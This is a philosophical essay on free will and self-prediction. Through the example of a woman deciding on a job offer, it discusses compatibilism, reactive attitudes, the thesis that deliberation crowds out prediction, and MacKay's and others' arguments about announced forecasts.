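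Bok's definition resembles the conditional reading of "could have done otherwise", and the case of Danielle, who can't bring herself to want to touch a blond dog, is a problem for it. Watson (1982), in the introduction to the collection *Free Will*, states the general objection that if raising my arm depends on my choosing to raise it, I can't raise it unless I can choose to. Bok could reply that Danielle fails the first part of the definition, because her fear, not her practical reasoning, determines what she does about blond dogs. An incompatibilist will then ask, as a critic of Pereboom might, how Ada can be capable of reasoning her way to a refusal that the past rules out.

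But Ada doesn't know which answer the past rules out, so it would be odd for her to stop considering refusal on those grounds. This is a good reason to use Bok's notion of possibility in deliberation. It doesn't show that the same notion is strong enough for desert, which is what many incompatibilists care about.

Bezuidenhout mainly questions how independent the practical standpoint is. For most of the book, Bok treats reasons as separate from causes, but in her conclusion she concedes that a chain of reasons has to end somewhere, perhaps in a person's character. If Ada ultimately values adventure over family because of her temperament, her reasoning rests on something that has causes and that she didn't reason her way into. The concession is consistent with determinism, but it revives the worry that Ada is not the ultimate source of what she does.

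### Strawson on resenting people and managing them

P. F. Strawson approached the conflict through the ways people treat each other. In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, he described a quarrel between "pessimists", who think that blame and punishment would be unjustified if determinism were true, and "optimists", who think they would still be justified because they regulate behaviour. Strawson thought the optimists had left something out. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent him only if he did it out of contempt. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings "reactive attitudes". They respond to the goodwill or ill will that people show us.

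Two kinds of plea can remove resentment. Suppose the manager promises Ada that her offer will stay open until six, then withdraws it at five. If he did so because head office gave him no alternative, Ada may stop resenting what he did, but she will still see him as someone who can keep or break a promise. If he did so because of a psychotic delusion, she has reason to suspend all her ordinary attitudes to him, at least for now. She would then take what Strawson called the objective attitude, which means seeing a person as someone to manage, cure or train. He contrasted it with the participant attitude, which people take when they are involved with each other.

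Someone can predict or explain a person's behaviour and remain a participant in her life, so the objective attitude is not the same as prediction. Ada's friend is 90% sure that she will accept the job, but he would still be hurt if she moved away without telling him. Strawson's contrast therefore doesn't match Kant's exactly.

Determinism doesn't give us a reason to take the objective attitude to everyone. It would have to show that everyone was like the deluded manager, but most adults in a deterministic world could still understand a promise and show goodwill. Watson summarises Strawson's further claim that the framework of reactive attitudes comes with human society, and neither needs nor permits a justification from outside. According to *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, Strawson's central argument is that no general thesis such as determinism could give us a reason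 to abandon these attitudes, and the common reading that we are psychologically incapable of giving them up is mistaken.

Incompatibilists reply that our practice already supports them. Watson imagines a member of a nudist club who stays dressed at dinner because of a phobia about exposing himself. They say we excuse him because factors beyond his control determined what he did, and that determinism would excuse everyone for the same reason. Watson doubts that we know enough about phobias to call them deterministic, and thinks that even if they are, that may not be what excuses the man. This seems right, because we would excuse him just as readily if his phobia left him a one in a thousand chance of undressing. He has an excuse because his own judgement has so little influence over what he does.

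Strawson thus removes one apparent contradiction. Resenting the manager involves believing that he showed ill will or disregard, and a full causal explanation of the ill will wouldn't show that it was absent. But Strawson doesn't say in what sense the manager could have acted differently, and he gives no independent argument that anyone deserves to suffer for what they did.

The two attitudes are also less neatly opposed than they first appear. Bennett, an admirer of the lecture, tried to explain how far they exclude each other and why, and admits that he failed. Watson describes loathing an American Nazi he saw in a documentary, without regarding him as someone he could reason with. Pereboom proposes a form of blame between the two. A person who protests against a wrong can ask the wrongdoer to explain himself and give him reasons to change, without claiming that he deserves to suffer. This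 suggests that people who gave up the idea of desert would not have to start treating each other as patients.

### Nagel's objection from the objective view

Thomas Nagel thinks the detached view of ourselves is harder to confine to its own task. His book *The View from Nowhere* (1986) is about how to combine a person's own perspective with an objective view of the same world, "the person and his viewpoint included", as quoted in The New York Review of Books. This is a problem for anyone who would assign the two views to separate tasks, because the objective view is meant to cover Ada's deliberation too.

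*Freedom, Transparency and the Public Sphere (1998)* describes Nagel's view that the desire for autonomy leads to a dilemma. Ada wants her decision to be her own, so she asks whether anything she hasn't noticed is influencing her. She realises that she likes the idea of moving because her parents always treated moving as progress, and she can now ask whether she agrees with them. But the standards by which she judges their view also came from somewhere, so she steps back again. If she keeps going, she ends up with a view so objective that it contains no decisions, only different ways the world might go. Each step seemed to give her more control, but the final view includes no agent who could exercise it. Indeterminism wouldn't help, because an undetermined event is also just something that happens in the world.

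Strawson would answer that we can't intelligibly make this criticism from outside our practices. Nagel rejects that answer in "Moral Luck", which is included in Watson's collection. He argues that we already excuse people for what lies outside their control. When we learn how much of someone's character and circumstances also lies outside her control, we are applying that ordinary standard to more facts, not adopting a new one from outside.

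The 1998 article replies that autonomy doesn't require a totally objective view, drawing on Donald Davidson's work on interpretation and remarks by Jürgen Habermas. This reply to the dilemma is sensible because Ada can check any particular influence on her decision while relying on her other beliefs and values, and she doesn't need to check them all at once. If she learns that her parents' attitude has misled her, she has corrected a mistake by her own standards.

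A view can also contain no decisions even if people do make them. The economist's model of the flow of workers between cities contains none, and nobody thinks it refutes Ada. To conclude that there are no decisions, Nagel would need the further premise that whatever the most objective view leaves out is unreal, which he doesn't believe. He thinks we lack an account of how the choice Ada is making and the events the scientist describes can be the same thing. In *A Passion for the Beyond*, a review of the book, Bernard Williams notes that Nagel ends his chapter on free will by saying that "nothing approaching the truth has yet been said on this subject".

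## Can people predict their own choice while they are making it?

Ada's friend is 90% sure that she will accept the job, and Ada seems able to make the same forecast, since she remembers at least as well as he does how often she has moved. Pereboom's account allows a deliberator to make such forecasts as long as she is not certain of her choice. But some philosophers hold that a deliberator cannot rationally have any credence about her choice until she has stopped deliberating.

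Isaac Levi called this the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction, and defended it in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). Wolfgang Spohn had argued for a version of it in 1977. The thesis concerns only a person's predictions about the choice they are making now. Levi allows Ada to have a credence about what she will choose next month, and her friend to have one about what Ada will choose today.

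In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes two versions of the claim that it does. On the weak version, Ada gives neither answer a credence of 0 or 1 while she is choosing between them, which is close to Pereboom's openness requirement. On the strong version, she gives them no credence at all, so she can't even think that she will probably accept.

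### Betting on one's own answer

One of Spohn's arguments for the strong version starts from how decision theorists measure credences. Suppose a ticket pays 5 units if it rains tomorrow. If Ada is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for 3.5 units, her betting rate for rain is 3.5/5, or 0.7. According to the betting interpretation, that rate is her credence in rain (Rabinowicz and Eriksson 2014, *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*).

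Suppose that accepting the job is worth 10 to her, declining is worth 8, and her credence that she will decline is 0.1. Someone then offers her a ticket that costs 1 and pays 5 if she declines. With the ticket, declining yields 8 + 5 − 1 = 12 and accepting yields 10 − 1 = 9. Without it, the best she can get is 10. So she buys the ticket and declines, and she would have done the same if her earlier credence had been 0.01 or 0.6. If her answer were outside her control, like the weather, the ticket would be worth only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to her, and she should not pay 1 for it.

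Other prices and prizes show what her betting does depend on.

| Price | Prize if she declines | Price ÷ prize | Net gain | Value of buying and declining | Her best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 4 | 12 | Buy and decline |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 9.6 | Refuse the ticket and accept the job |
| 4 | 7 | 0.57 | 3 | 11 | Buy and decline |

At the same ratio of price to prize, she buys one ticket and refuses another, and she buys the third at a much worse ratio. Her choice depends only on whether the net gain is more than 2, the amount by which she originally preferred accepting. She therefore has no betting rate for declining, and Spohn concluded that she has no credence about declining either.

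Rabinowicz found a gap in this reasoning, because buying the ticket is not the same as deciding to decline. If Ada buys it and then accepts the job anyway, she ends up with 9. Let *p* be the probability that she would decline after buying. Compared with the 10 she could have had, the ticket is worth buying only if

12*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 10,

which means that *p* must be more than 1/3. So her betting does depend on a prediction about herself, unless she is certain that she will do whatever is best.

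He then repaired the argument. Even if Ada isn't certain what she would do with the ticket, the offer makes her more likely to decline, and an offer that changes her credence can't measure what it was before. Rabinowicz accepts this, but infers that credences are not always betting rates rather than that Ada lacks one. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives a similar example. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake, and his confidence would drop. It would be strange to conclude that he had no opinion before the offer.

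This reply assumes that bets only measure credences. Frank Ramsey's 1926 theory instead defines a credence as a disposition to choose some gambles over others. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, show that under this definition Ada can have no credence about the gamble she is now choosing, so the strong version is true within Ramsey's theory. But the definition leaves out opinions that people plainly have. As Hájek points out, someone deliberating in a restaurant can judge that she is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and that either is more likely than a shot of petrol.

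Rabinowicz also describes a bet that wouldn't affect Ada's motives. She commits herself to the bet without any idea whether she will have to buy the ticket or sell it. Buying would give her a reason to decline and selling would give her a reason to accept, so the commitment gives her neither. If *P* is her credence that she will decline, *S* the prize and *C* the price, then buying is worth *PS* − *C* to her and selling is worth *C* − *PS*. A cautious person, who looks only at the worse of the two, commits herself only if neither is negative, which requires *C* = *PS*. With a credence of 0.1 and a prize of 5, Ada would agree only at a price of 0.5. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever so ignorant about which side of a bet they will be on, but the example shows that betting could in principle reveal a credence about a present choice.

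### Levi's argument from the purpose of rules

Levi combines betting with the weak version of the thesis. Suppose the ticket pays 5 if Ada accepts, and she already prefers to accept. At any price below 5 she does best to buy the ticket and accept, and at exactly 5 she loses nothing by doing so. Her betting rate for accepting is therefore 1. If that rate is her credence, she is certain that she will accept, and the weak version then implies that declining is no longer one of her options.

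The same reasoning applies to every decision in which one option is worse than another. The worse option would stop being an option before the agent could reject it, and a rule to choose the best option would never exclude anything. Levi thinks that principles of rational choice must sometimes exclude something the agent could have chosen. So he gives up the assumption that leads to this result, that Ada has credences about her options and bets according to them.

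Rabinowicz objects that Ada might be willing to buy the ticket *and* accept without being willing to buy the ticket on its own. Similarly, a motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be glad to swerve and accelerate together, but should not accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi answers that this changes the example, because he is discussing someone who can choose the whole combination and knows that she will carry it out. If Ada has to consider the bet apart from her answer, she is no longer treating her answer as something to decide, so there is no deliberation that could prevent her from predicting it.

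That is a fair answer to the example of the motorist, but it weakens the link between bets and beliefs. A person's willingness to pay 5 for a ticket that she can cash whenever she likes shows that she controls whether it pays, but not what she expected to do before the offer. Levi's position is also much weaker than the slogan about crowding out suggests. He says that his argument is conditional on equating credence with betting rate, and that Ada *could* have credences about her answer without incoherence, but that they would be "a useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation.

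Hájek raises two other objections to the argument. Ada may doubt that she will choose rationally, since she has probably made some bad decisions before. And even if she is certain that she will choose the better answer, she may not yet know which answer that is. She finds out by deliberating, and until then both answers remain serious possibilities for her.

### Do credences about one's own options do any work?

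Spohn had a simpler argument, which doesn't mention bets. When Ada evaluates accepting, she considers what would happen if she accepted, how likely each outcome would be, and how much she would like it:

value of accepting = Σ P(outcome | accept) × value of outcome.

The probability that she will accept does not appear in this sum. She chooses the answer she likes most, however probable it is, so Spohn saw no sense in attributing such probabilities to her. Textbooks define P(outcome | accept) as P(outcome and accept) divided by P(accept), but Rabinowicz and Hájek, who both reject the strong version, allow that she could have the conditional probability without the other two.

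The decision theorist James Joyce agrees with Spohn that Ada's credence about her answer gives her no reason for or against it. "I will probably accept, so I should" is bad reasoning. According to Liu and Price, Joyce thinks these credences help explain how deliberation leads to action. Ada grows more confident that she will decide to accept as accepting looks better to her, and less confident as declining looks better. Her deliberation normally ends when she is certain which she will decide to do. In a similar model by Brian Skyrms, an agent starts with a credence that she will choose each option and calculates the options' values. She then raises her credence in those that have a higher value than her present state of indecision, and repeats the calculation until she settles.

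Rabinowicz describes situations in which this feedback matters. Suppose Ada badly wants to avoid a former colleague, who is good at guessing where she will live and intends to live there too. As she inclines towards accepting, she thinks it more likely that he has already rented a flat in the new city, so accepting looks worse. When she inclines towards declining, she thinks it more likely that he is staying, so declining looks worse. Her changing credences about her own answer affect how she evaluates her options and explain why she can't settle, so Spohn's premise has exceptions.

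Even where the premise is true, his conclusion doesn't follow. Hájek thinks credences are mainly for representing uncertainty, and that their use in decisions is secondary. Rabinowicz asks why Ada should discard a useless opinion if it does no harm. At noon she had good evidence that she would probably accept, and she didn't lose it by starting to deliberate at four.

### How a question about the future becomes a decision

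On the strong version, Ada's credence would vanish at four and return at six, although at four she learned nothing that could have changed it. Hájek objects that this conflicts with the standard Bayesian view that people should revise their credences only when they learn something. Ada would also lose other credences. If she is sure that her sister will be upset if and only if Ada accepts, then she can have no credence that her sister will be upset. In another of Hájek's cases, someone studies a file about an unnamed person's decision, forms credences about what that person will do, and then discovers that the file is about her. It would be odd if this discovery left her without those credences.

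Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are ordinary. An airport arrivals board shows no arrival time while its flaps are spinning. Similarly, a detective might be 75% confident that the butler did it, then find new evidence and need time to think about it. While she is thinking, it would be misleading to say that she is 75% confident, and there isn't yet another figure to report. If deliberation is a way of updating one's view of what one will do, Ada may be between credences too.

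The comparison removes some of the strangeness, but it supports only a gap that would shrink if Ada thought faster. Liu and Price therefore add a deeper reason from Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks Ada whether she believes it is raining, she looks out of the window rather than examining her state of mind. Philosophers call this transparency, because she looks through the question about her belief to a question about the weather. Similarly, if someone asks what she is going to do about the job, she normally considers the salary, the manager and her sister, and answers by deciding.

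In one example, the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest each morning whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. The guest answers the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. After a week of bad predictions, the owner sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he *expects* to order it today. The second question now seems to repeat the first. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a decision as leaving someone with a view of her future that rests on her reasons for acting, not on evidence of what is likely.

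Liu and Price conclude that deliberation prevents an agent from forming a belief about her own act from evidence, as an observer would. They do not deny that Ada can learn what she will do by deciding, or that she might keep a record of an earlier credence. They also warn that the dispute is partly about words. If Ada's phone calculated that she would probably accept, one could call Ada and her phone together an agent with a credence about its own choice. But Liu and Price use "agent" only for whoever takes responsibility for the decision, so the phone's forecast isn't Ada's.

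Transparency explains why "What will you do?" so often sounds like a request for a decision. But Ada can take it as a request for evidence and still keep deliberating. At half past four she might ring her landlord and say, "I haven't decided, but I'll probably be leaving, so you may want to start looking for a tenant." Unlike the phone's forecast, hers rests on her own memory, and she acts on it. Levi holds that one proposition can play different parts in different decisions, so he could reply that "Ada accepts" describes an option when she is choosing an answer and a fact to be estimated when she is choosing whether to ring the landlord. She could then have the forecast while deliberating, and the thesis would only restrict how she uses it.

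### Resolutions that people often break

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, agrees with many of Hájek's criticisms but argues that he misses the best version of the thesis. A diner who decides on red wine will almost certainly get it, but the difficulty appears when people decide to do something they may fail to carry through. In a case she takes from Berislav Marušić, a woman is thinking of running a marathon, which would need months of training. She has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes she will keep this one, she seems to be ignoring her evidence, but if she believes she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run.

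Vavova compares the first runner with a reliable one who can enter only by winning a place in a lottery, with a 30% chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both women. But the first runner controls whether she keeps up her training, while the second has no control over the lottery. Vavova thinks that if the first runner regards her record like lottery odds, she treats something under her control as if it weren't, and may bring about her own failure. As a practical example, Vavova cites an estimate that women hold only 16.6% of full-time posts in philosophy, and asks what a woman who hopes for such a career should make of it.

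She proposes that deliberation *complicates* prediction. The runner should take her record seriously, because it is evidence that training will be difficult and that she may need a partner or a better plan. Someone trying to quit smoking would be foolish to ignore how often people fail. But neither of them should treat this evidence as settling what they will do. This account is more useful than the strong version, which would leave the runner with no credence to learn from. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) likewise argues that the objections to self-prediction don't justify a blanket ban on using it in deliberation, although what a fully strong-willed person should do still has some bearing on what the rest of us should do.

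It is less clear what the runner's credence should be. Vavova suggests that she might rationally be more confident than her record warrants, because success is up to her. That seems wrong, since success was also up to her when she gave up before. Another suggestion, that she should be less sure that 30% is the right estimate, avoids this problem. She might also keep the credence of 30% and still resolve sincerely, if a sincere resolution requires a real commitment to train but not a belief that she will succeed. She would deny her own control if she waited to see whether she trained, but not merely by having the credence.

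### Velleman's epistemic freedom

In Joyce's model of deliberation, Ada could go from being confident that she will accept to being confident that she will decline without learning anything new about herself. Joyce found this puzzling because, with most beliefs, such a change would be irrational. His answer, which Liu and Price quote at length, draws on J. David Velleman's "Epistemic Freedom" (1989).

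Some beliefs are self-fulfilling. Suppose Ada is sure that believing she will accept would lead her to accept, and that believing she will decline would lead her to decline. Then she is entitled to either belief, though not both, whatever other evidence she has, because adopting it will give her evidence for it. Velleman and Joyce think a deliberator's beliefs about her own decisions are like this, so she may set aside her evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi hardly disagree here, because Levi's side uses "intention" for what Joyce calls a self-fulfilling belief, and adds that a belief follows once the intention is formed.

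The strength of this entitlement depends on how reliably the belief leads to the act. Ada can accept by sending one email, so if she decides to accept, she can be nearly certain that she will. The runner can decide to train all winter, but in the past deciding has often not been enough. She is therefore not entitled to be certain that she will finish the training, even though she is free to decide on it.

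Epistemic freedom might explain why both answers seem open to Ada. It is compatible with determinism, because her evidence would permit either belief even if the past allowed her to form only one. It also requires more than ignorance, since not knowing which ticket won yesterday's lottery doesn't entitle her to pick one and believe that it won. This fits Deery and colleagues' claim that people experience their options as more than unknown. Epistemic freedom would also explain why the sense of openness fades once she has sent her answer.

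But a person can have epistemic freedom without feeling that the outcome is open. Imagine an anxious man who knows that he will sleep if he believes he will, and lie awake if he believes he won't. He is entitled to either belief, yet he may feel that he has no control over whether he sleeps, because he can't fall asleep by considering the reasons for sleeping. Ada, however, can accept by considering the reasons for doing so. Her confidence that her decision will take effect makes her belief self-fulfilling, and probably also makes both answers seem open to her. If so, epistemic freedom mostly accompanies the sense of openness without explaining it. It does explain one part of that sense, namely why Ada can admit that her record suggests she will accept and still not feel that it obliges her to.

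### Which versions survive

The landlord's call refutes the strong version as a claim about what Ada can believe, and no argument from betting shows that her forecast is irrational. A rule about reasoning still stands: the probability that she will accept is not itself a reason to accept. Levi, Spohn and Joyce all endorse this rule, and Hájek's objections don't apply to it. Under the rule, she can still consider facts that vary with her choice, such as where her former colleague will live, and plan for her own later weakness, as the runner does.

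The weak version survives too, if "certain" means leaving no room for doubt. Hájek notes that a diner who is certain she will choose red can still choose white, and may go on deliberating to check her reasoning. He is right about what she can do, but if she thinks checking might change her mind, she isn't yet certain, and if she thinks it couldn't, she is no longer deciding between the two. *Prediction and Decision* contains a harder case. It is like Korsgaard's example of a device in the brain, except that the neuroscientists tell their volunteer in advance that they will send him for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them, so he predicts the walk before he has decided to take it. When lunchtime arrives, he may still decide to take it, for reasons that seem good to him. But if he is certain he will go, he can't seriously weigh going against staying in.

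## Can an observer tell people what they will choose and still be right?

The neuroscientists who told their volunteer that he would go for a walk needed a forecast that would stay correct after he heard it. Some forecasts become wrong because the person hears them. Suppose Ada's friend rings her at five and tells her she is going to accept the job. This may irritate her so much that she declines, although she would have accepted if he had kept quiet.

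Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, thought that the difference between hidden and announced forecasts could help reconcile freedom with determinism. In "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (1960), he set out to refute the familiar argument that determinism would make our impression of choosing freely an illusion that comes from ignorance. According to that argument, if physical causes fix everything that happens in Ada's brain, a fully informed observer could infer her answer from the state of her brain before she gave it. Some defenders of freedom reply that quantum events make the brain partly random. MacKay thought that randomness would take responsibility away from people, so he granted determinism for the sake of argument.

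### MacKay's argument

The argument grew out of a thought experiment about a "cerebroscope", a machine that displays what its wearer is thinking. *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*, a thesis on his work, traces it to the discussions of a London club whose members included Alan Turing. If the wearer watched the screen while it displayed what she was seeing, the picture would feed back on itself, as when a video camera points at its own monitor. If the machine displayed her beliefs and she believed what she read, it would have to add that she believed that she believed it, and so on without end.

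MacKay assumes that Ada's beliefs can't change without a change in her brain. Suppose a scientist works out at four o'clock exactly what state her brain will be in at six. If he hides this description from her, it is correct, and he is right to believe it. But if he shows it to her at half past five and she believes it, she will be wrong, because her brain will no longer end up in the state he calculated for a brain that never received the description.

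The scientist might try to allow for the effect of telling Ada. In *Man as a Mechanism*, a talk that presents the same argument, MacKay (1960) grants that this works for some facts. Reading a report on her breathing may make Ada breathe faster, but the scientist can calculate the increase beforehand and give her a figure that will be correct once she has read it. MacKay thought this was impossible for the part of the brain that takes in the description, since that part would already have to be in the state that the description was about to produce.

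His more careful version is about what Ada would be obliged to believe. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, MacKay (1970) defines "unconditional assent" as assent that someone is logically committed to, whether she likes it or not, because she accepts the data and theory behind a claim. Anyone who accepts astronomers' data and theories is committed in this way to their dates for future eclipses. Ada is committed to a forecast in this way only if she would be right to believe it and wrong to disbelieve it.

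The scientist's original description becomes false if she believes it. He could instead prepare one that will be correct if she believes it. She would be right to believe that description, but she would also be right to disbelieve it, because her disbelief would make it false. MacKay concludes that she is not bound to accept any such description. At four o'clock she would be right to believe that she has a decision to make, and that nobody will make it if she doesn't.

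### What the scientist knows and Ada does not

One obvious objection is that the scientist still knows what Ada will do and she doesn't, so this shows only that he can't tell her. C. Tinker sets out MacKay's reply in an article that JLS (2011) reproduces in *Grice's "Indeterminacy"*. An ignorant person lacks something that would be knowledge if she had it. If Ada doesn't know when the last train leaves, for example, anyone with a timetable can tell her. But the scientist's description would be false if Ada had it, so it would not be knowledge.

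MacKay went further and denied that the hidden description is true, on the grounds that a truth must be valid for everybody. But a sentence can be true even if a particular person's believing it would make it false. Suppose a letter from her sister is waiting at Ada's flat, and Ada has no idea. The sentence "Ada has no idea that the letter is there" is true now, although it would be false if she came to believe it. C. J. F. Williams made a similar objection in 1960 with the sentence "A is mistaken in thinking *p*", which may well be true even though A can't sensibly say it about himself. MacKay answered that the person in Williams's example has made a mistake, whereas Ada has not. This defends Ada's reasoning well, but doesn't affect whether the forecast is true.

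Ada can also believe that the description is correct without knowing its contents. The scientist can seal it in an envelope, which she can open at seven to check. So there was something about her future that she didn't know at four. MacKay's reply shows that she couldn't have used the description to settle her decision, but not that her answer was open in any stronger sense.

The philosopher William Hasker argued this point with the story of Osmo, who finds an old book that correctly describes his whole life. It ends with his death in a plane crash, which he tries and fails to avoid. MacKay could agree that Osmo isn't free, because the book is right whether or not Osmo believes it. But Hasker thought that a forecast designed to allow for Ada's reaction threatened her freedom just as much. If the scientist has correctly worked out that she will believe him, the fact that the forecast would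 have been false if she hadn't doesn't make her free. MacKay replied that Hasker was confusing what Ada is psychologically able to reject with what she is rationally obliged to accept.

Tinker sides with MacKay against Hasker but thinks the two mean different things by freedom. Hasker requires that some acts have no sufficient cause before they happen, while MacKay requires only that no forecast be binding on the agent. If they do differ in this way, MacKay's argument can't persuade an incompatibilist, because she will reject his definition of freedom.

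The definition also has trouble with people whose minds are made up. MacKay's argument works best for a complete description of Ada's brain, but a forecast that she will accept the job contains much less information. Suppose the job is so good that she would accept it no matter what anyone predicted. She would be right to believe the forecast and wrong to disbelieve it, so by MacKay's test she would not be free. That is implausible, since Mill was right that people don't feel less free when their friends are sure what they will choose. In his reply to Hasker, as JLS reproduces it, MacKay also says that an outcome is up to Ada unless its causes are now independent of her thinking. This is a better test, and she passes it, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone can predict her choice.

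### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

Whether an observer can announce a correct forecast depends on how people respond to it. Suppose the friend tells Ada the probability *p* that she will accept. She dislikes being predictable, so a higher figure makes her less likely to accept. Let the true probability, once she has heard the announcement, be

*r*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.5*p*.

If he announces 0.8, the true probability is 0.4. If he had announced 0.4 instead, it would have been 0.6. Further corrections give 0.5, 0.55 and 0.525, and each of them is slightly wrong. MacKay had this kind of chase in mind when he wrote in 1954 that a person would always be "one jump ahead" of anyone who tried to allow for the effect of a prediction on him. But the friend doesn't have to make the corrections one at a time. He can look for a figure that makes itself correct:

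*p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p*, so 1.5*p* = 0.8 and *p* ≈ 0.53.

If he told 100 people like Ada that they had a 53% chance of accepting, about 53 of them would accept.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved a general result of this kind in "The Predictability of Social Events" (1954). If the quantity being forecast has a lowest and a highest possible value, and the outcome changes continuously with the announcement, without jumps, then at least one announcement is correct. For a probability, let *r*(*p*) be the actual probability when the forecaster announces *p*. Since *r*(0) can't be less than 0 and *r*(1) can't be more than 1, the graph of *r*(*p*) starts on or above the diagonal line where the outcome equals the announcement, and ends on or below it. A graph without jumps must therefore meet the line at some value of *p*, called a fixed point.

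A fixed point can exist even if step-by-step corrections never reach it. If *r*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, a forecaster who starts at 0.8 will alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, but an announcement of 0.5 would be correct. The forecaster must still know how people will respond, and the theorem doesn't provide that information.

Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, makes a related objection to MacKay. In a deterministic world, the effect of telling Ada a forecast follows the same laws as everything else in her brain, so a powerful enough method might find a forecast that already accounts for its own effects. Fink admits that this is a fallible intuition. Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem supports it for quantities that vary smoothly, such as probabilities and prices, but the theorem doesn't cover a flat prediction that Ada will accept or that she will decline, because there are no values in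 between. She could respond to such a prediction in four ways.

| If he predicts that she will accept | If he predicts that she will decline | Which prediction is correct? |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts | She accepts | Only "accept" |
| She declines | She declines | Only "decline" |
| She accepts | She declines | Either one |
| She declines | She accepts | Neither |

The friend can therefore tell her what she will do and be right unless she always does the opposite of what he predicts.

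Even a correct forecast may interfere with Ada's deliberation if it makes her certain of her answer. Fink suggests that she could still deliberate whenever the forecast was not on her mind, since people don't always think about everything they know. He concedes that this would be "a little schizophrenic". Mr Hawkins did something similar when he forgot about the bowling. But Fink's suggestion doesn't explain how Ada could deliberate while she remembers what her friend told her.

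### Contrary agents and contrary machines

Michael Scriven argued in "An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior" (1965) that a sufficiently contrary person could make a forecaster's prediction wrong even if the forecaster kept it secret. The person, who has the same data, laws and computing power as the forecaster, works out the prediction and then does something else. Scriven took this to show that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, even if determinism is true.

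David Lewis and J. S. Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed that the forecaster and the contrary person would both have time to finish their calculations. To predict the contrary person's choice, the forecaster has to work out that person's calculations, which include working out the forecaster's own. In the simplest case, each must go through all of the other's steps and then take at least one more. If the forecaster takes *m* steps and the contrary person takes *n*, both can finish only if *m* > *n* and *n* > *m*, which is impossible. A fast enough forecaster could finish against any particular contrary person, and vice versa, so Scriven's argument doesn't show that any one person could defeat every forecaster.

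A forecaster's speed stops mattering if he has to reveal his prediction. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, imagines a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes red if given the prediction "green", and green if given the prediction "red". Anyone who can write a simple computer program could build one, and nothing in it needs to be random, yet even Laplace's intelligence couldn't give it a correct prediction.

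Ismael's explanation has two parts. The first is a further reason why nothing *inside* the world could be Laplace's intelligence. Even in Newton's physics, a list of past events, however long, doesn't determine what happens next unless we add that nothing else could interfere. The second is that the forecaster's announcement is one of the causes of what the box does, so he would have to know what he was going to predict before he could predict it.

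The second part seems enough to explain the box. The forecaster doesn't need to know the state of the universe to predict which light will flash. If he has seen the wiring, he can write "red" on paper, feed the box the prediction "green", and be right about the light. But he can't feed the box a correct prediction. A member of MacKay's audience, Major C. W. Hume, asked him about a similar case. A physiologist calculates that a man will choose prunes "out of cussedness" if he hears that he will choose porridge, so the physiologist writes down "prunes" and tells him "porridge". MacKay replied that the physiologist couldn't claim that the man ought to believe him. That is true, but the physiologist's written prediction was still correct.

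The philosopher Amanda Askell gives a version with probabilities in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*. A machine predicts people's next acts with 99% accuracy as long as they don't see its forecasts. Bob is a rebel. If he sees a forecast that gives him a 50% or higher probability of doing something, he doesn't do it, and if the probability is lower, he does. So *r*(*p*) is 1 when *p* is less than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The jump at 0.5 breaks Grunberg and Modigliani's continuity condition, and *r*(*p*) never equals *p*, so no announcement is correct. An announcement of 0.5 would be correct if Bob tossed a fair coin whenever he saw that figure, but Askell is considering people who don't use random methods to decide.

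She points out that three assumptions can't all be true:

1. Some process always correctly predicts the outcome of any process.
2. Some process always does the opposite of any forecast it receives about itself.
3. Someone successfully runs the two together.

Computer scientists give up an assumption like the first when they accept that no program can tell whether every other program will eventually stop. In stories about time travel, people usually give up the second and say that a man who goes back to kill his grandfather is bound to fail. Askell thinks Bob's case may require us to give up the first, but that this shouldn't worry us much, because we can hardly expect a forecast to always be right when it affects the thing it predicts. Her conclusion is reasonable if forecasting includes telling Bob the forecast. Someone who knew his rule and kept quiet could predict exactly what he would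 do after seeing any given figure.

Bob is also an exception to the rule that the probability of an act is not a reason for or against it. If he enjoys proving forecasters wrong, a forecast that he will accept a job gives him some reason to turn it down.

### Is the power to defy a forecast a kind of freedom?

Ismael thinks we are free largely in the sense that we can defy any prediction we hear and can decide without evidence dictating the answer. But her box can defy predictions too, and nobody thinks the box is free. MacKay anticipated part of this problem. When Major Hume asked whether a computer could be in the same position as a person, MacKay answered that programmers could reproduce the logic of the situation, but that a computer handles only symbols for beliefs, so the question of what it would be right to believe doesn't arise for it. This reply may protect MacKay's argument, which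 depends on belief, but it gives no reason to connect freedom with defiance.

A free person doesn't have to be contrary either. If Ada's friend predicts that she won't set fire to her flat this evening, she could prove him wrong only by doing it, and she is no less free if she doesn't. The box has to contradict every prediction, whatever the consequences. Ismael says that a more sophisticated system would take its other desires into account and wouldn't always defy a forecast. That is much closer to what Ada can do, but then what matters is how she responds to reasons, and a forecast is only one of the things she can respond to.

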